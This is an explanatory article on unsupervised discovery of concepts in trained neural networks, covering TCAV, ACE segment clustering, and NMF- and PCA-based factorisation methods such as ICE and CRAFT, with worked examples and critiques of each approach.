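# Unsupervised discovery of concepts learned by trained networks

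## What it means to find a network's concepts without labels

Unsupervised concept discovery methods try to identify what a trained neural network has learned to tell apart. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and searches them for recurring patterns, which may correspond to a wheel, a striped texture or a group of related words. The researcher does not specify the patterns beforehand, and interprets each one afterwards by looking at the inputs in which it is strongest. The methods do not change the network's weights.

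*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical result. The researchers ran their program on photographs of police vans and an image classifier that recognises them. The patterns most important for recognising the vans included the tyres and the police logo, which nobody had labelled.

### The numbers inside a network

Take a network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, for instance one score per class, and cut it at some layer. The encoder part $h$ computes everything up to the cut, and the head $g$ computes everything after it:

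$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

The numbers $h(x)$ are the activations of $x$ at that layer. The cut only marks where the researcher reads the activations and does not change the network.

Many image classifiers are convolutional, which means they run the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's activations as a cube, with positions in the image along two sides and channels along the third. Flattening the cube gives a table with one row per position and one column per channel, and stacking the tables of many images gives the activation matrix $A$. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) use activations from a layer of ResNet-50 with 49 positions and 2,048 channels. For a thousand images, $A$ would have 49,000 rows and 2,048 columns.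 Averaging the activations over positions first would leave one row per image.

The same scheme applies to language models. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one vector per token, so each row of $A$ is the vector for one token in its context. In *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) recommend using one row per token for models that generate text. For models that classify text, they recommend using the vector of a single marker token that stands for the whole passage.

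Each row of $A$ is a point in a space with as many dimensions as $A$ has columns. A direction in that space is a vector $v$, and the dot product of a row with $v$ measures how far the row extends along it. The simplest direction is a single channel, whose vector has a one in one place and zeros elsewhere. Most directions mix many channels, and much of this literature relies on the observation that such mixtures can have a meaning that no single channel has. A concept vector is a direction or point that represents one concept.

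Attribution means dividing an output among the things that contributed to it, such as pixels, words, channels or concepts. Poché and colleagues sort the methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output, which is the limit of the same procedure as the changes get smaller. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple gradient rule that multiplies an activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. Applied to pixels, attribution yields a heat map. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, object that a heat map shows where the important region is but not what in it mattered. Concepts are meant to provide that missing information.

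### Starting from labelled examples

Unsupervised concept discovery developed directly from a method that needs a person to name the concept first. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through $h$, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier draws a flat boundary through activation space. The vector $v$ perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector for "striped".

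She then takes real zebra pictures and nudges their activations a little way along $v$. Write $g_k$ for the score of class $k$, here "zebra". The rate at which the score changes is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which that rate is positive:

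$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Only the sign of the derivative counts. A direction that raises the zebra score slightly in every picture gets a 1, while one that raises it greatly in six pictures out of ten gets 0.6. Kim and colleagues point out that a different measure could account for the derivative's size.

A more serious problem is that any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against new batches of random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras failed this test.

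With that safeguard, TCAV works well for the concepts people choose to test. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with captions written into them. They varied how often the captions were wrong so that they could check independently whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the true answer. Fifty people who judged the same thing from heat maps were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

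TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of and gathered examples for. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. In their own results for photographs of basketball, the concept that mattered most to the classifier was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst using TCAV could have confirmed quickly that jerseys mattered, but only if she had already suspected it. Some patterns would be even harder to suspect because no word for them exists. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water, and raises the possibility that a network learns abstractions quite alien to people.

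Kim and colleagues listed the automatic identification of concepts as future work. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) describes how research moved from visualising single units to matching units with labelled concepts, then to labelled directions in 2018, and in 2019 to patterns that nobody had labelled, with ACE, the clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues.

Labels are still an advantage when the concept is already known. *Position* (2025) argues this for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a large dictionary of which few entries are active at once. They do worse at detecting a specified concept than simple baselines such as logistic regression on the original activations, which is expected because the rebuilt activations hold strictly less information. Their good results come from finding concepts that nobody had specified. Discovery is therefore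 useful for generating hypotheses, and labelled data is often better for testing them.

### The steps of discovery

The methods differ a good deal in their mathematics, but they share an outline.

1. The researcher chooses inputs and a layer. The inputs may all come from one class, as in ACE, or from a broad collection of text. The layer affects what can turn up: Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could pick out colours at every depth of a network, while they picked out people and objects better in later layers.
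2. She runs the inputs through $h$ and stacks the activations into $A$.
3. An algorithm groups the rows of $A$ or decomposes them. Grouping puts each row into one cluster. Decomposition writes each row as a mixture, $A \approx UV$, in which the rows of the dictionary $V$ are the concept vectors and an entry of $U$, a coefficient, records how much of one concept one row contains.
4. For each concept she pulls out the inputs with the largest coefficients, as image crops or stretches of text.
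5. She names the concept from those examples, or has a language model propose a name.
6. She tests it.

Fel and colleagues show that the two options in the third step are closer than they look. Both can be written as the search for the $U$ and $V$ that minimise the squared error

$$\|A - UV\|_F^2$$

and the methods part ways in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be. Clustering with the common k-means algorithm is the case in which every row of $U$ contains a single one and otherwise zeros, so that each activation has to count as an instance of exactly one concept. Looser restrictions let several concepts share a row.

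Unsupervised discovery still depends on human choices. The researcher picks the inputs, the layer and usually the number of concepts, and the method cannot find a pattern that the chosen inputs never contain. Naming the concepts also takes human judgement. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* finds several channels that all respond to floppy ears but appear to differ in the droop, length and surroundings of the ear. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences.

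### In the data, in the activations, or in use

Saying that a network "uses wheels" involves three claims: that wheels recur in the data, that the activations represent them as a distinct pattern, and that the head $g$ relies on this pattern to compute the output. Each claim can be true without the next, so a cluster of wheel pictures is not enough to show that the network uses wheels.

Police vans illustrate the last gap. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so Ghorbani and colleagues expected pieces of asphalt to form a coherent cluster. But asphalt mattered little when the network predicted the class, while the lettering "Police" mattered a lot.

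In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) separated the second claim from the third by experiment. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training set, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a labelled property off the activations, to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. It was 82.9 per cent accurate when the network had been trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The activations therefore encoded tense about equally well whether or not it could help with the task.

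Much of that information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, again on mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. In an experiment with artificial data, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was noise with respect to the task. These experiments used small networks that predate today's language models, but a probe's success shows only that information is present, whatever the network's size.

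Discovery faces the same problem, arguably in a worse form. An algorithm that fits $U$ and $V$ to $A$ never runs $g$, so its output alone cannot be evidence about what $g$ does. A tidy pattern in $A$ also need not come from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its result in its title; transformers are the design behind current language models. If a metric gives similar scores to a trained network and one with random weights, a high score is weak evidence that the network learned anything. Finding out whether a model uses a concept requires changing the concept in the activations and observing the output.

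### What counts as a concept

The literature has no single definition of "concept." Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sort uses of the word into four types, including attributes that people define in advance and clusters of similar samples that a network has learned. Schwalbe reserves the term "semantic concept" for notions that natural language can describe. Taken strictly, this definition would exclude some of the most interesting things we might discover, such as the shimmering light on the water.

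Ghorbani and colleagues declined to define "concept", remarking that a precise definition "is not easy". Instead, they listed properties that a concept should have if people are to understand an explanation built on it. Its examples should be meaningful on their own and mean roughly the same thing to different people. They should also resemble one another and differ from the examples of other concepts. Finally, the concept should be necessary for predicting the class. The first two properties depend on human observers and the third on the network's behaviour, so no formula for a pattern in $A$ could guarantee them.

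Kůr and colleagues do give a formal definition, and it gets its generality by leaving all of this out. A concept is any function $c$ from inputs to the interval $[0,1]$, where 0 means that the concept is absent, 1 that it is present, and values between are degrees. To tie the function to a network, they read it off the activations in two stages:

$$c(x) = \sigma(\pi(h(x)))$$

The probe $\pi$ extracts a representation of the concept, and $\sigma$ turns that representation into a degree of presence. For "striped" in TCAV, $\pi$ is the linear classifier's score and $\sigma$ returns 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. For a cluster, $\pi$ checks whether the cluster's centre is the nearest one. The two stages are separate because a representation can be more than a single number, such as a map with one coefficient for each position in an image or a vector with several dimensions. Unsupervised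 discovery means constructing a set of probes without annotations that specify their meaning, usually together with a decoder that rebuilds $h(x)$ from the extracted representations.

The definition is useful because it puts clusters, directions and sparse features into one notation. It is also very permissive, since a random direction satisfies it once a suitable $\sigma$ is attached. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of a concept needs separate evaluation, and four tests for this recur in the literature.

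A concept is coherent if its examples look like one thing to people and differ from the examples of other concepts. It is important if changing it changes the network's output. A set of concepts is complete if together they contain enough information to recover that output. The set is stable if another run, data sample or random start yields the same concepts.

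## Clustering image segments by their activations

The simplest definition of a concept is a cluster of image pieces whose activations lie close together. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) uses this definition. It takes a trained image classifier and photographs of one class, and returns groups of similar pieces, ranked by their importance to the class. In the notation $A \approx UV$, the rows of $A$ are the pieces' activations and the rows of $V$ are the cluster centres.

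### How ACE sorts photographs of police vans

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 100 classes at random, including police vans, and took 50 training photographs from each.

The program first cuts each photograph into segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It does this three times, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 segments, because a coarse cut may keep a whole van together while a finer one isolates a tyre or a patch of road. That makes about 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 for the class. Ghorbani and colleagues considered using neural networks that outline meaningful objects, but these need more computation and mostly work at one resolution. SLIC is fast, but some of its segments contain several things, or nothing recognisable.

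The program then passes each segment through the network separately. Inception-V3 only accepts images of a fixed size, so the program surrounds the segment with grey (value 117.5, which the network treats as zero) and stretches the result to fit, without preserving its proportions. A tyre therefore enters the network as a large, possibly distorted tyre on a grey background. The program records the network's activations for each segment at mixed_8, a late layer.

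The next step groups the segments by the Euclidean distance between their activations, which earlier research had found to be a good measure of how similar two images look. The k-means algorithm starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns every segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

$$\sum_{s} \min_{1 \le j \le K} \|h(s) - \mu_j\|_2^2$$

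where $s$ runs over the segments and $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. Ghorbani and colleagues set $K = 25$. They also tried two algorithms that choose the number of clusters themselves, but k-means followed by filtering gave the best results.

The filtering has two parts. The program keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, then discards a whole cluster unless it meets one of three conditions:

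- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- They come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more segments than photographs.
- There are more than twice as many segments as photographs.

With 50 photographs, the last two conditions require more than 50 and more than 100 segments, so they only make sense if they refer to the cluster's size before trimming. Asphalt is common, so it passes easily. Grass that appears in only one picture would need to fill more than 100 of that picture's 145 or so segments, so the program will almost always discard it.

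Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's segments in place of examples labelled by an analyst. A sample command in the released code, *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), repeats this test against 40 sets of random photographs. The direction the test uses need not point towards the cluster centre, which Schwalbe describes as ACE's concept vector. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked among the top four concepts.

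### What the rankings revealed

Many of the rankings matched intuition, but others exposed correlations in the training data, as when basketball jerseys ranked above the ball. ACE also split some objects into parts. For "carousel", it found the lights, poles and seats as separate concepts, and the lights scored higher than the seats. TCAV ignores the size of an effect, so this ranking does not show that the lights raised the carousel score more than the seats did.

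ACE also returned apparent duplicates. In one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues did not determine whether the network represents them differently or whether the clusters should have been merged. A few other clusters looked incoherent, but none ranked among the top five concepts for any of the 100 classes.

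Trimming each of the 25 clusters to at most 40 segments leaves no more than 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments, so the program discards about six in seven. The people who found ACE's concepts coherent in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments saw examples from near the center of each cluster, so their answers provide little evidence about the segments further out.

Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool that runs ACE on many classes and then clusters the resulting concepts across classes. They extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes. The second clustering linked white fur in white wolves to white fur in Samoyed dogs, and stripes in zebras to stripes in lionfish. They also used the tool to examine the network's mistakes. When the network mistook one police van for an ambulance, the ambulance concepts had slightly more influence on that picture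 than the police van concepts did.

The most useful example is "tiger cat", a class of domestic cats. Many of its concepts looked like random patches, and the concept that counted most strongly against the class was tiger stripes. The network had classified 11 photographs labeled "tiger cat" as tigers, and all 11 appeared to show actual tigers. The incoherent clusters had helped to reveal these labeling errors.

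### The layer and the number of clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers. Earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects, so they chose mixed_8, which seemed the best compromise. Huang and colleagues used GoogLeNet, a middle layer called mixed4c, and 10 clusters per class. Their three most influential zebra concepts were all stripe patterns, as one might expect from a layer that is better at matching textures. But the two studies differ in network, layer and number of clusters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

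Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) provide cleaner evidence about layers in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* because they clustered segments at every convolutional layer of a single network, VGG16. For the class "tow truck", they found oriented patterns and the colour brown at the first layer, wheels and regions of asphalt at the eighth, and a concept they describe as "wheel on the road" at the ninth. The last layer had only two broad concepts, one for foreground objects such as the trucks and one for the background. Examining only that layer would not reveal that the network distinguishes wheels.

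The number of clusters, $K$, determines their average size. Sorting 7,250 segments into 25 clusters puts an average of 290 in each, while 10 clusters would average 725. A smaller $K$ might have merged the three ocean clusters, but it could also have merged tyres with other dark, round things. The network doesn't determine $K$, and researchers often choose it with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is higher for well-separated clusters, whether or not the classifier relies on the distinctions between them.

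The number of segments also affects which concepts ACE scores highest. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) ran ACE on a network that detects cracks in concrete. When they cut each image into 15 or 50 segments, the highest-scoring concepts contained cracks, but with 200 segments those concepts contained none.

### Stretched segments on a grey background

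The concrete network is a good test because cracks are known to be the only feature that distinguishes the two classes, and the network was 99.9 per cent accurate. Yet 80 per cent of the concepts that ACE found showed plain concrete, and most of those that did show cracks scored close to 0. Taken at face value, a score of 0 means that moving the activations towards "crack" lowers the "cracked" score in every picture. That is hard to believe of such an accurate network, so the problem is probably how ACE prepares the segments.

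Posada-Moreno and colleagues point to several possible causes. Convolutional networks are sensitive to scale, so a hairline crack stretched to the width of the image may no longer produce the activations of a crack. SLIC also cuts along edges, and a crack is an edge, so the cut removes the surroundings that make it recognisable. Finally, ACE trains its linear classifier to separate stretched segments on a grey background from whole random photographs. The stretching and the grey may be the easiest differences for the classifier to pick up, in which case the score would partly measure how the segments were prepared.

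Their own method, SPACE, avoids these problems by cutting the image into equal squares and repeating each square like a tile until it fills the input. It does the same with the random pictures for the TCAV test. In each run on the concrete images, SPACE found one concept, a crack, with the maximum score of 1. The comparison is somewhat biased towards SPACE, because it uses a heat map of what mattered to the network to discard 90 per cent of the squares before clustering, which prevents plain concrete from forming a cluster. The researchers also judged by eye which concepts were relevant, and they chose industrial images in which scale matters. Stretching probably does less harm in ordinary photographs, where a van may be near or far. Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice the size of the other.

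Another way to remove the fill is to change how the network processes the segment. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Balasubramanian and Feizi pass a mask through the network along with the image, and at each layer they discard values that depend only on the hidden area. At the border of the segment they fill in the average of neighbouring visible values, so that the convolutions have input values there.

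Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, adopted this for HU-MCD, a successor to ACE, but found that it needed adjusting. If the mask follows the outline of a tyre exactly, averaging outwards from the edge can blur away the tyre's round shape. They therefore let the first layer process a few pixels beyond the mask and apply the masking only after that. They also shrink masks that cover more than a quarter of the image, which are often background, because the edge of the background would otherwise reveal the object's outline.

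Kowal and colleagues cut out the segments and set everything else to zero, although it might seem easier to run the whole photograph through the network once and read off the activations at each segment's position. They explain that in a deep layer, the activations at each position also depend on the surrounding image, so a cluster of "tyre" activations could partly be a cluster of vans. Cutting out the segments removes this context but brings back the artificial background.

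### Patterns that the filters discard

ACE's filters can discard a rare pattern even if the network relies on it. Suppose five of the 50 police van photographs carry a photographer's watermark, and the network has learned to use it. The watermark would need more than 100 segments to survive, an average of more than 20 per photograph. ACE would almost certainly miss it, although finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use a discovery method. Grobrügge and colleagues object more generally that ACE does not measure how much information its filters remove. Their own method tracks what its concepts leave out, but it still counts only clusters of more than 50 segments as concepts, according to the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*.

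Conversely, clustering can pick out common patterns that do not matter to the classifier, such as asphalt, and ACE relies on its final ranking by TCAV score to place them low. Jain (2023), in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)*, used ACE's clusters as training labels for a new classifier. There was no trained classifier to explain yet, so Jain skipped the TCAV scores and treated every cluster as equally important. On handwritten digits, the new classifier reached 94.7 per cent accuracy, against 92.8 for an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, it was less accurate than the ordinary network. Jain suspects that many of the clusters captured forests and water instead of birds, though the experiment did not test this.

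### Better segments

Colour is a crude guide to object boundaries. *FACE* (2025) compares ACE with three methods that factorise activations, and ACE did substantially worse on tests that add or remove concepts and measure the effect on the prediction. The paper attributes this to SLIC, which relies on colour and produces fragmented segments with artificial borders. That may well be right, but the methods also differ in other ways.

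One remedy is to use a better segmenter, such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained network that outlines objects in almost any image. In *Explain Any Concept* (2023), Sun, Ma and colleagues used SAM to split a photograph into objects, then estimated each object's contribution to the prediction by its Shapley value, the average change in the output when the object joins a random selection of the others. Computing this on the original network took more than 24 hours per image, so they trained a small substitute for each image, which cut the time to about four minutes. Their method does not cluster anything across images, so it can show that a tyre mattered in one photograph but not that tyres are a recurring pattern. They also found signs that SAM works less well on some unusual kinds of image.

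HU-MCD uses SAM and does cluster segments across images. Grobrügge and colleagues took 400 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes, again including police vans, and set the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph. They replaced k-means with an algorithm that looks for groups of activations lying in a common subspace. One concept it found for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph.

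Forty-one people looked at a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. They chose correctly 70 per cent of the time for HU-MCD and 43 per cent for ACE, where guessing would give 20 per cent. This is strong evidence that HU-MCD as a whole produces more recognisable concepts than ACE, but it does not show how much of the gain came from SAM, because the masking and the clustering also changed.

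Kowal and colleagues instead take the segments from the network under study, because they argue that segments based on colour have no necessary connection to the features the network computes. They start with the whole image at the deepest layer and group positions with similar activations. They then carry each group's outline to the preceding layer and divide the group again, using the silhouette score to decide how many pieces to make.

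The same argument applies to SAM, which learned from outlines people had annotated. Its segments will tend to be things people would outline, which makes the concepts easier to recognise. If a classifier relies on something no person would outline, SAM is likely to split it up or merge it with its surroundings. Segments from the network's own activations should capture such patterns better, though people may find them harder to name.

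### Vision transformers

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and compute a vector for each, which can include information from all the other patches. They suit segment clustering better in one respect because, as Grobrügge and colleagues note, they can leave out patches, which reduces the need to fill the area around a segment with grey.

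Recent work on transformers has mostly used other methods. *Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters activations for whole images at several layers and describes each image by the sequence of clusters it falls into. One group of 40 images shared a path whose labels began with "forms", "shapes" and "light" and ended with "urban", "transportation" and "community interactions". Labels like these describe a type of scene and could not distinguish a van's tyres from its lettering.

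*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) works with patches but factorises their activations instead of clustering them. The factors reconstructed the activations with an accuracy of 0.98, but deleting concepts had almost no effect on the prediction, and the maps of where each concept occurred were too diffuse to pick out parts. The paper concludes that methods designed for convolutional networks do not transfer directly. Clustering the same patch vectors would probably have the same problems, because each vector mixes in information from the whole image and so represents its own patch poorly. Passing each segment through the transformer separately would avoid that mixing but remove all context.

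### One concept per segment

K-means assigns every segment to exactly one cluster, a limitation that better segments and masks don't remove. If a segment shows the bottom of a tyre and a strip of road, ACE has to count it as tyre or as asphalt, unless there are enough such segments to form their own cluster. The "wheel on the road" concept that Kowal and colleagues found in VGG16 looks like such a cluster. It appears as a new concept, although the previous layer already had separate concepts for wheels and asphalt.

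Cutting each photograph three times helps a little, because the same pixels can belong to a tyre in one cut and to a whole van in another. Jain's version goes further by drawing a sphere around each cluster centre, large enough to contain all of the cluster's segments, and counting a segment as an example of every concept whose sphere contains it. But each segment is still either inside a given sphere or outside it. To record that a segment is mostly tyre with some asphalt, the entries of $U$ would have to take values between zero and one.

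## Factorizing activations into additive parts

Matrix factorization lets one row of $A$ contain several concepts in different amounts. It treats a concept as a part, a row $v_j$ of the dictionary $V$, and approximates the activations $a_i$ of each image piece by a sum of parts, weighted by the coefficients $u_{ij}$:

$$a_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_{ij} v_j$$

### One objective, three sets of constraints

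Fel and colleagues write the methods as one minimisation problem with different constraints:

$$\min_{U,V} \|A - UV\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \text{each row of } U \text{ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros} & \text{(k-means)} \\ VV^\top = I & \text{(PCA)} \\ U \ge 0,\ V \ge 0 & \text{(NMF)} \end{cases}$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the rows of $V$ to be perpendicular and of length one, but its coefficients can be positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in $U$ or $V$. NMF suits the many convolutional networks whose layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

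Lee and Seung showed in 1999 that NMF tends to produce part-based representations. This is mainly because NMF doesn't allow negative numbers. If a part adds something to a row that the row doesn't contain, no other part can subtract it, so the fit gets worse. The algorithm therefore tends to find parts that really do occur together with others.

When the activations are non-negative, the best NMF solution fits at least as well as k-means and at most as well as PCA with the same $k$. PCA achieves the smallest squared error possible with $k$ directions, by a theorem of Eckart, Young and Mirsky. Every k-means solution also satisfies the NMF constraints, because a cluster centre is an average of non-negative rows.

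### Four images worked by hand

Suppose a layer has three channels. Wheels activate the first and third, and lettering activates the second and third. Four images have these activations:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side is the two-part NMF solution, with zero error. The parts are $(1,0,1)$ for the wheel and $(0,1,1)$ for the lettering. The fourth image contains two units of wheel and one of lettering.

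NMF can identify the parts here because the first two images each contain only one of them. If $A$ consisted of just the third and fourth images, the mixtures $(1,1,2)$ and $(2,1,3)$ could serve as the parts and fit equally perfectly. The scale of each part is also arbitrary, since doubling a part and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged. Coefficients can therefore rank images by how much wheel they contain, but comparing the amounts of wheel and lettering requires fixing the lengths of the parts first.

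K-means with two clusters must put each mixed image in one of them. Of the seven possible splits, the best puts the first, third and fourth images together and leaves the second alone, with a squared error of 2. The coefficients of the two mixed images then omit their lettering, some of which is averaged into the "wheel" centre, about $(1.67, 0.67, 2.33)$. With three clusters, one of several equally good solutions puts the mixed images in their own cluster, much like the "wheel on the road" concept in VGG16.

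PCA also fits the four images exactly. Its two directions are approximately

$$v_1 = (0.37,\ 0.45,\ 0.82), \qquad v_2 = (0.73,\ -0.68,\ 0.04)$$

The first resembles an average image, and the second contrasts wheels with lettering. PCA describes the second image, which contains only lettering, as 3.78 times $v_1$ minus 1.92 times $v_2$. In other words, it starts with a general mixture and subtracts the wheel. Both methods find the same plane through the data, but PCA chooses its axes so that each captures as much of the remaining squared size as possible. (This calculation follows the objective above literally. PCA software usually subtracts the average image first, in which case the direction with mixed signs comes first and is proportional to $(5,-7,-2)$.)

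### ICE factorises every position

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaces ACE's segments and clusters with a factorization of the network's activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already used NMF to display activations.

ICE runs whole photographs of one class through the network and takes the activations of the last convolutional layer. Each position in each photograph becomes a row of $A$, so a hundred photographs with 49 positions each give 4,900 rows. NMF then finds one dictionary for all the rows. Since every position has its own coefficients, each concept has a small map of where it occurs. ICE rescales this map to run from 0 to 1 and highlights the region above 0.5. It illustrates each concept with the photographs in which the concept's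 average coefficient is highest.

This method needs one pass through the network per photograph, compared with about 145 for ACE, and it doesn't need grey filling. But a "tyre" pattern may partly reflect the surrounding van, a problem that Kowal and colleagues avoided by cutting out their segments.

"Invertible" refers to the fact that multiplying $U$ by $V$ gives approximate activations, which the head $g$ can process. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the head averages the activations over positions and applies a linear classifier. If $\bar{u}_j$ is the average coefficient of concept $j$ over the image, and $w$ and $b$ are the class's weights and bias, the score computed from the reconstruction is

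$$g(UV) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{u}_j \, (v_j \cdot w)$$

Each concept therefore has the same weight $v_j \cdot w$ for the class in every image. If $w = (1,-1,1)$ in the example, the wheel has a weight of 2 and the lettering a weight of 0, so the lettering contributes nothing to this class even though it is present in the activations. At earlier layers the head is not linear and the weight can vary between images, so ICE uses an average derivative instead.

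Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and k-means by replacing the activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much the predictions changed. They used 5 to 50 concepts per class, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species. K-means clustered the same positions that NMF and PCA factorised, so this comparison isolates the effect of the methods' constraints better than a comparison with ACE would. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and k-means did worst. With at least 30 concepts, classifying from NMF or PCA reconstructions reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent, but this test used only five candidate classes per image.

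PCA was accurate, but people found it much harder to match image regions to its concepts than to NMF's. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a picture similar to the example above: if only positive amounts of "eyes" and "mouth" mean anything, a direction that points towards negative values has no clear meaning.

### CRAFT factorises random crops

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also used NMF, but returned to ACE's idea of feeding pieces of images to the network. They start with images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their labels, because the aim is to explain the network, and its mistakes can reveal what it relies on. For example, the analysis of the "chain saw" class includes photographs that the network wrongly assigns to it.

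The program takes random rectangular crops and resizes them to fill the network's input. Unlike ACE's segments, these crops have no artificial background, and many networks are trained on crops. The program averages each crop's activations over all positions to get one row of $A$ per crop, then factorizes $A$ into 25 concepts. It ranks the concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when a concept's coefficients vary.

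For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. For the dog breed "English springer", the most important ones appeared to be eyes, noses and fluffy ears. When CRAFT was applied to a network with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" mainly reflected colour, so the recognisable parts depended on training, at least in this case.

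If the activations at each position are a sum of parts, their average over positions is a sum of the same parts with averaged coefficients. But averaging also mixes everything in the crop, and the four-image example shows that NMF can identify the parts only if some rows are nearly pure. Random crops probably help, since a small crop is more likely than a whole photograph to contain only a wheel. Resizing still changes the scale, so CRAFT could have some of the trouble with fine cracks that Posada-Moreno and colleagues found with ACE.

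### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Late layers can merge concepts that earlier layers keep separate. A classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, and training tends to make the activations within each class more similar in layers closer to the output. A concept found near the end of the network may therefore look like a mix of different things.

CRAFT deals with this by applying the factorization again:

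1. The analyst picks a concept that is hard to understand, such as one of those found for "parachute".
2. The program selects the crops whose coefficients for that concept are above the 90th percentile, roughly the top 10 per cent.
3. It passes those crops through the network again and reads the activations at an earlier layer.
4. It factorises these activations into sub-concepts.

ACE and ICE can be seen as a single step of this procedure because they take images of one class, which the last layer groups together, and decompose them at an earlier layer. CRAFT lets the analyst decompose the resulting concepts further, and people generally judged the sub-concepts to be more coherent than the concepts they came from.

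The threshold affects what the second factorization can find. If a concept occurs in 60 per cent of the crops, the program examines only the strongest sixth of its examples, so a variant of the concept that always has moderate coefficients would be missing from the sub-concepts. The procedure also needs enough crops of each kind, which could be a problem for classes with few photographs.

### Coefficients for a new image

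Once $V$ is fixed, CRAFT can describe a new image or crop with activations $a$ by solving a non-negative least squares problem:

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \|a - uV\|_2^2$$

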